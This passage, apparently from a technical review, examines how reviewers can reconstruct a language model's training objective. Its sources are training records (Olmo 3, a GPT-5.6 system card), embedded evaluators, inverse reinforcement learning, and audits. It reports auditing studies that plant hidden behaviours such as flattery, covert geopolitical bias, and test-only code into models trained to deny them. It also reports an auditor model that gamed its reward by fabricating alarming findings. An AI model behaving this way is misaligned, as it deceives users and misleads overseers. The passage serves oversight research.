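| Entry | SFT | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Base model | Think model after SFT | Think model after preference tuning |
| Data | Synthetic examples with long reasoning | Pairs of contrasting answers | Prompts with and without a checkable answer |
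| Loss or reward | Next-token loss on answers | DPO | Automatic checks, and a judge's score where no check exists |
| Reference model | None | Think model after SFT | None, because there is no KL penalty |
| Training time | 36 hours for each candidate | About 18 hours for all candidates | About 5 days, then 21 more for Olmo 3.1 |
| Candidates | Four learning rates, then merging | Several learning rates | Several runs, of which the best continued |

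The teacher entry for SFT includes DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, and the data entries include the safety shares that Tice and colleagues reproduced. A reviewer can take $\beta$ and the post-training learning rates from the developers' configuration files.

For the preference pairs, Ettinger and colleagues followed Delta Learning, which contrasts answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Nobody writes a reward function, so the implicit reward is whatever distinguishes the two answers, which includes correctness but can also include length, format and tone.

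The developers of Olmo dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, as Ackermann and colleagues report, so the reward's influence keeps growing with the number of steps. After first releasing the 32B model, they continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 processors and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The extension used about twelve times as many processor-hours as one SFT candidate. Both models would have the same list of losses and rewards, so a reviewer needs the number of steps to tell them apart.

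The Instruct model went through the same types of stages with different data. The 7B Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, so it went through two rounds of SFT, although all the variants branch off from the base model in the pipeline overview.

The starting checkpoint affects how we should read the safety results for Olmo 3. On SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues measured a rate of unsafe answers 36 points lower for Instruct after SFT than for the base model. If the Instruct run started from the published Think checkpoint, about 30 points of that drop had already occurred by then, and the Instruct data contributed the other 6. Comparing only the base and Instruct checkpoints would credit all 36 points to the Instruct data. We can't tell from these checkpoints whether the Instruct data alone would have achieved the whole improvement if training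 had started from the base model.

The Instruct model's preference data also contain a length penalty. Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the lengths of the answers in the pairs to encourage concise responses. The loss has no term for length, so a reviewer can find this penalty only in the data or in the code that prepared them.

### The composite objective as far as the record allows

For Olmo 3 Think, the entries lead to this approximation:

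$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big(\frac{r_{\text{pairs}}(x,y)}{\beta} + \tau\, r_{\text{RL}}(x,y)\Big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The rewards $r_{\text{pairs}}$ and $r_{\text{RL}}$ come from preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and each applies only to the prompts its stage covered. The formula starts from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the policy after SFT, because SFT doesn't add a reward to the sum.

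The weight $\tau$ takes the place of $1/\beta$ in reinforcement learning. It grows during training at a rate that depends on the network, so it has to be measured. Suppose the model solved 20% of a set of similar problems before reinforcement learning and 80% afterwards, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The odds of a correct answer rose from 0.25 to 4, a factor of 16, so $\tau = \log 16 \approx 2.8$. Other problems would give other values, so a single $\tau$ is only a summary.

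| Part of the objective | What the public record provides | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ | The checkpoint, its data and its code | How much each source contributed |
| $r_{\text{pairs}}$ | Every pair of answers | Which differences between the answers the model learned from |
| $\beta$ | The configured value | The effective value, if training stopped before the optimum |
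| $r_{\text{RL}}$ | The prompts and the code for scoring | How reliable the judge's scores were |
| $\tau$ | Checkpoints before and after the stage | One value that holds for all prompts |
| Checkpoint selection | The benchmarks and the number of SFT candidates | How the losing candidates differed in other traits |

The formula for the 7B Instruct model has the same form but uses that model's rewards, and its $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ depends on both rounds of SFT. The second round probably dominates on prompts that the Instruct data cover well, but the model may keep more of the Think model's behaviour on other prompts.

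Even this unusually complete record doesn't provide a formula that could replace the original training. Both reward terms rely on the assumption that each prompt can be treated separately, and $F$ doesn't include checkpoint selection. The record is still enough to identify which data, rewards and starting points to vary in an experiment.

### The same entries for a closed model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) is a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its safety tests and known risks. It covers new versions of two ChatGPT models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, and has one paragraph on data and training. The following shows how much of the eight entries a reviewer can fill in from that paragraph and the card's section on teenage users.

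| Entry | What OpenAI discloses |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Nothing |
| Data | Public internet data, data from partners, and data from users, human trainers and researchers, without shares |
| Loss or reward | Nothing |
| Reference model and $\beta$ | Nothing |
| Learning rate and steps | Nothing |
| Filters | Filters for personal information and harmful content, without thresholds or amounts removed |
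| Teachers | Nothing specific |
| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | Test results, but no rule |

The missing starting checkpoint is a practical problem because OpenAI released models with the same names in July and kept using them in other products. A reviewer can't tell whether the August models were trained further from the July ones, so they can't tell whether an earlier review of the July models still applies.

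OpenAI mentions additional safety training data that teach the models not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers, encourage age-restricted challenges or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. This shows that the objective includes such a term. But a reviewer would also need to know what share of the training data these examples make up and at which stage they were used, since even a small amount of data can have a large effect in the last stage.

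The description of the data is also too general to distinguish one model from another. The GPT-5.6 system card repeats, almost word for word, a sentence from the card for an earlier OpenAI model, o3. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes the o3 sentence and gives OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquired that model's data.

The test results give some evidence about checkpoint selection. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on a simulated-conversation test about self-harm, but OpenAI released it after online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses. A worse score on one safety test therefore did not by itself stop the release. The reviewer would still need to know what results would have stopped it and whether OpenAI had compared other candidates.

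OpenAI is far more specific about how it scores its health benchmarks. On one of them, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, because longer answers can otherwise earn higher scores. The same problem can arise in training, so a reviewer should ask whether the training rewards had a similar correction. A reviewer of Olmo 3 could look for one in its public code and data.

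### Access that could fill the gaps

Outside evaluators have recently gained access to some of these missing records. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six-member team uses company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The access followed a September pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Gyges' *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Amodei said that embedded evaluators should help assess training pipelines as well as finished models, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

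Gyges rejects that comparison because METR's staff have social ties to people at AI companies and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Both objections have some force for a judgement about overall risk, but they matter less for a stage-by-stage record, because a second evaluator with the same files could check whether the first recorded the correct reference model or learning rate.

Publication is the harder problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this can limit what evaluators publish. METR could freely publish its main conclusions on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.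 METR was allowed to say so, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". This left the committee in the same position as any other outside reader.

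OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme has four outside assessors, each with a separate task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that allow them to receive checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documentation, depending on what each assessment needs.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Entries it could help to fill |
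|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert their developers' control, and whether training rewarded this | Data, rewards and checkpoints relevant to that question |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and rollouts from that stage |
| Transluce | The quality of internal alignment tests after post-training | The tests that may guide the choice of checkpoint |
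| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Changes between checkpoints |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the task that comes closest to reconstructing the objective. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and investigate whether training gave models an incentive to subvert control. To do this, the team needs to know which behaviour earned reward, and its access includes records of the changes OpenAI made to training. Apollo Research's earlier *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint cannot catch incidents that arise earlier in development. Such tests also cannot show which stage introduced a reward.

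The limits on publication differ between assessors. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz also reports that Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. Such conversations may be the only source for details that nobody wrote down, such as why a team preferred one checkpoint to another.

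Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has narrower access, which it says is not comparable to an employee's. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce will also report publicly which requests for further access OpenAI declined.

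Critics interviewed in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) made a similar point about the whole programme. One noted that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

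None of the four tasks is to reconstruct the full sequence of stages, but assessors could publish parts of the record without revealing much to competitors. For example, they could state which checkpoint each stage started from, which checkpoint served as its reference model, and whether it had a KL penalty, while withholding the data and the value of $\beta$. An outside reviewer could then at least work out which stages' rewards can still appear in the composite objective.

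## Inferring the objective from the finished model

A reviewer with no training records can still compare a finished model with an earlier one, search it for unwanted behaviours, and check its probabilities for signs that it was trained on particular documents. How much these methods reveal about the objective depends mostly on whether the reviewer also has the base model.

### What the probabilities determine

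In the earlier example, the three stages' rewards, each divided by its $\beta$, added up to 2 for the guess, 6 for the correct answer and 5 for the refusal. A reviewer who has the base model and the final model can work backwards from the log-ratio between them, which is the implicit reward.

| | Guess | Correct answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Final model | 0.051 | 0.801 | 0.147 |
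| Log of final over base | −2.61 | 1.39 | 0.39 |
| Lead over the guess | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Each log-ratio is the true sum minus the usual unknown constant, here 4.61, so the leads of 4 and 3 are exact.

Many training histories would produce the same leads. The developer might have run the three stages. They might instead have run a single preference stage with $\beta = 1$, in which the guess scored 0, the correct answer 4 and the refusal 3. Scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.3 with $\beta = 0.1$ would also fit. The last two histories contain no safety stage. The reviewer therefore can't tell which stage supplied which part of the sum, or separate a reward from its $\beta$.

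A reviewer who has only the final model cannot infer even the summed reward without assuming a starting policy. Different assumptions lead to quite different rewards for the same model.

| Assumed starting policy (guess, correct, refusal) | Correct answer's lead over the guess | Refusal's lead over the guess |
|---|---|---|
| The true base model (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| All three equally likely | 2.7 | 1.1 |
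| A base model that often refuses (0.10, 0.20, 0.70) | 2.1 | −0.9 |

In the last row, training appears to have favoured guessing over refusing, which is the opposite of what happened.

Longer answers add another ambiguity. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for adding a token $a$ to a partial text $s$ as

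$$r(s,a) = v(s) + \lambda\log\pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\,v(s')$$

where $s'$ is the text with the new token, $\lambda$ is the weight on variety and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The function $v$ gives the value of a partial text, and any choice of $v$ yields a reward for which the policy $\pi$ is optimal. If $\gamma = 1$, the values cancel over a whole answer except at its two ends. A reviewer could then recover an answer's total reward, up to a constant for the prompt, but not how the developer distributed it over the tokens. A reward for each good step of reasoning can look the same as a single reward for the final answer.

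Raw log-ratios also exaggerate changes in very unlikely tokens. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9. A rise from 1% to 90% matters far more to a user, but its log-ratio is only 4.5. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports this problem in a comparison of Llama and Gemma models and weights the ratios to reduce it.

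### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Researchers first used it in fields such as robotics, where it is easier to demonstrate a task than to write down a reward for it. For a language model, the demonstrations are its answers, usually compared with those of an earlier version.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters). They trained both with reinforcement learning to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. To recover that reward, they trained a scoring layer on the model's internal representations to score non-toxic text higher than toxic text.

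The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models with these rewards. For the 70-million-parameter model, the measured probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.7% with the original reward and to 6.2% with the recovered one.

These results provide little evidence that the method could find an unknown reward, since the researchers chose toxicity as the contrast in advance. The recovered reward was also ambiguous. Eight versions from a single run classified sentences about equally well but scored them differently, with some mainly penalizing toxic text and others mainly rewarding non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits a new task, but it is a drawback for a reviewer who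 wants to know what the developer rewarded.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, dealt with the ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over rewards. They updated it in five rounds, each with new pairs of answers from before and after training, and it narrowed with each round. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters. A model trained on the distribution's average reward after the first round learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself or breaking off. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. On helpfulness, which is harder to define, the recovered reward agreed with the true preference in only about 73% of pairs.

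A narrow distribution can still be misleading because it leaves out uncertainty about the reward's form and scale. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features and sets its scale in advance. More pairs of answers won't reveal $\beta$, but choosing more informative pairs can remove some of the other ambiguity. *Learning from Failures* (2025) reports that concentrating on pairs the recovered reward gets wrong shrinks the set of rewards that fit.

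Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested reward recovery on more varied targets in *IR³*. They trained Llama-2-7B separately against five known reward models. For each prompt, they mixed one answer from the trained model with four from the model before training, and taught a new network to pick out the trained model's answer. The network's scores serve as the recovered reward. The method needs only samples, so it would also work for a model that doesn't reveal its probabilities.

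The recovered and true rewards ranked answers similarly, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89, and scored the same answer higher in 84% to 88% of pairs. Beigi and colleagues also trained a fresh copy of the original model on each recovered reward. A judge model rated the new models' answers above those of the originally trained models 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. This experiment comes close to the direct test of a composite objective.

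The network can also help a reviewer look for unintended terms in a reward. Beigi and colleagues split a reward model's score into contributions from internal features, then looked for features that made unusually large contributions to the scores of answers that exploited the reward. In a reward model biased towards length, they found features for verbose elaboration, repetition and unnecessary caveats. The method needed roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the exploit, so a reviewer must already suspect a particular kind of problem.

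Each of the three studies recovered a single known reward from a single stage. A reviewer who used the same methods to compare a base model with a finished one would at best recover the sum of the rewards from all the stages, along with any changes from SFT.

### Assuming a form for the reward

A reviewer can also reduce the ambiguity by considering only rewards of a particular form. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) searches for rewards written as short Python programs. A language model reads successful and unsuccessful attempts at a task and writes several candidate reward functions. It then revises them after seeing the cases they score wrongly, and the search keeps the best candidates from each round.

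GRACE infers rewards for simulated agents, not for language model training. In BabyAI, a set of tasks in a grid of rooms, eight successful attempts per task were enough for GRACE to find programs that perfectly separated successful from unsuccessful states. An agent trained on one such program covering many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for an agent trained on the true reward. But on a task that involved opening a matching door, the success rate was 35% with the inferred program and 79% with the true reward. A program can therefore classify the recorded examples perfectly and still be a poor substitute for the true reward in training.

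A reviewer could compare a reward recovered as a readable program with the developer's documentation line by line. The idea probably suits RLVR best, since unit tests and length penalties are already code. It is much less suited to recovering a preference for a certain tone. Sapora and colleagues also found that the method performs poorly when the program has to process many measurements, as with a simulated humanoid robot.

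Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrow a form from psychology. In their test, someone has baked a cake that deserves, say, one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The language model picks one of eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The researchers assume that it chooses phrase $u$ for a true rating $s$ with probability

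$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\big[\omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}\big]\Big)$$

The three utilities $U$ measure how informative the phrase is, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it presents the speaker as balancing honesty and kindness. The researchers want to infer the weights $\omega$. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how consistently the model picks the best phrase.

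This method needs only the finished model's answers, so Murthy and colleagues could apply it to closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They also followed two open models through preference training with two datasets and two algorithms. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of base model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the algorithm.

The formula looks like the closed form for a KL-penalized stage, but it omits the starting policy. The fitted weights therefore include preferences the model had before any reward training. They can describe how a finished model balances honesty and kindness, but a reviewer shouldn't read them as the weights the developer set.

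### Searching for planted behaviours

An audit looks for a particular hidden tendency rather than trying to reconstruct the whole reward. To measure how well audits work, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and check whether an auditor finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) does this with 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or writing code that only passes the given tests. The researchers planted the behaviour in each model using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model in one of two ways not to admit to it.

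The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. With ordinary chat, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many varied text openings, which the investigated model then continued outside the chat format. Tools that examine the model's internal activity were less effective overall.

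Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest, whose models had learned their behaviour from conversations and been explicitly penalised for confessing. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

These figures don't include a false-alarm rate. Every target had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses weren't penalised, so we can't tell how often the agent would flag a normal model. That rate matters a lot when hidden behaviours are rare. Suppose 5% of models have one and an auditor detects half of those. If it also flags 1% of normal models, 72% of the models it flags have a hidden behaviour. If it flags 10% of normal models, only 21% do.

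*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, October 2026) addresses false alarms. Rosu and Wang trained Haiku 4.5 as an auditor on targets whose system prompts contained a hidden behaviour. Their first reward was based on how concerning the findings were, and their second on whether the auditor had found the planted behaviour. The auditor gamed both, by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it had not established.

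A third reward, from a judge that compared two investigations of the same target, was harder to game. Half of the training used targets with nothing planted, which Rosu and Wang found necessary to keep false alarms low. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The auditor also scored 99.6% for avoiding false alarms. We can't compare the quality score with AuditBench's percentages because it is not a detection rate. A behaviour written into a system prompt may also be easier to find than one in the model's parameters, although Rosu and Wang report that the auditor's skill carried over to AuditBench's fine-tuned models.

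Planted behaviours are much easier to score than whole objectives because the researchers know the answer and can state it in a sentence. A whole objective has many terms and weights, and several versions of it can be equally correct. In the three-answer example, a single stage with scores of 0, 4 and 3 explains the final model as well as the three real stages do, but a grader with a list of the real rewards would mark it wrong. A fairer test would compare behaviour, as Beigi and colleagues did, but this takes a training run for every proposed objective and covers only the prompts tested.

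An auditor who finds that a model flatters users has identified at most one term of the objective, and still doesn't know its weight or which training stage it came from. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely in ordinary training.

### Traces of the training data

A finished model can also reveal something about its training data. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They repeated its official mid-training on 50 billion tokens but replaced a small part of the data with new documents. These came from 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty, with one document from each pair chosen at random. They compared the resulting model with the official one, which was trained on the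 same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

Training on a document once raised the average probability of each of its tokens by about 2% relative to the matched document. Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the official post-training. The effect fell to 70% of its original size after SFT, rose to 90% after DPO and was 89% after reinforcement learning.

That is still too little to identify most individual documents. Before post-training, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of documents outside the training data caught only 3.8% of those in it. If one in 500 of the tested documents had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms. Documents repeated in training are easier to detect. The same kind of test caught 41% of scientific papers that the model had been trained on four times and 79% of those it had been trained on eight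 times.

A collection of documents is much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, a test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. The same calculation gives about 21 pairs after post-training. These numbers depend on having a very similar comparison model. Before post-training, the test needed 14 pairs when the comparison model was trained on the same data in a different order, but 87 when it was the published checkpoint from before mid-training. Tests without any comparison model did little better than chance.

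The unseen documents must also come from the same kind of source as the documents being tested. Training on some scientific papers also made other papers more probable, and this increase was larger than the additional increase for papers the model had seen. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with unseen posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in over 99.9% of trials.

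The final trace doesn't show when the model saw a document either. Early documents left a larger trace at first, because the learning rate was higher, but later training erased more of it. By the end of mid-training, the traces of early and late documents were about the same size.

### Filling gaps in the record

These methods become more useful when a reviewer has part of the record. Suppose the developer of the model in the three-answer example discloses the three reward functions and the base model but not the values of $\beta$. If $w_i$ is the unknown weight of reward $r_i$, each answer gives one equation:

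$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{final}}(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \sum_i w_i\,r_i(y) - \log Z$$

The correct answer leads the guess by 4. Both earn the preference reward, but only the correct answer earns the verifiable reward, so the verifiable reward's weight must be 4. The refusal leads the guess by 3, which is the safety weight minus the preference weight, so weights of 4 and 1 fit as well as the true values of 5 and 2. A fourth answer that no stage rewarded, such as an off-topic reply, would determine both weights, because the guess's lead over it would equal the preference weight.

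The results are effective weights, so they also reflect stages that stopped early. A reviewer should repeat the calculation on many prompts. If the weights differ widely between prompts, no single set of weights describes the training well. The calculation also assumes that no SFT stage came between the two models. If one did, the reviewer should start from the checkpoint after SFT.

| Method | What the reviewer needs | What it can add to the record | What it leaves open |
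|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratios | Probabilities from the starting and final models | Effective weights of rewards already listed | The order of the stages |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Answers from both models | An approximate reward where the record lists none | The reward's scale, and its source if there were several stages |
| Fitted model of choices | Answers from the final model | The balance between goals the reviewer names | Whether that balance came from rewards or from pretraining |
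| Audit | Conversations with the final model | A behaviour that no listed reward explains | Its weight and the stage it came from |
| Test for training documents | Probabilities from the final model and a very similar one | Whether a particular collection was in the data | Its share, and when the model saw it |

For a closed model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, an outside reviewer can usually only run audits and fit models to its choices. If an audit finds a behaviour, the reviewer can ask the developer to trace it by retraining or by swapping the answers in the SFT data. An audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden behaviour, since AuditBench's agent missed the planted behaviour in 42% of its runs even with the best tool.
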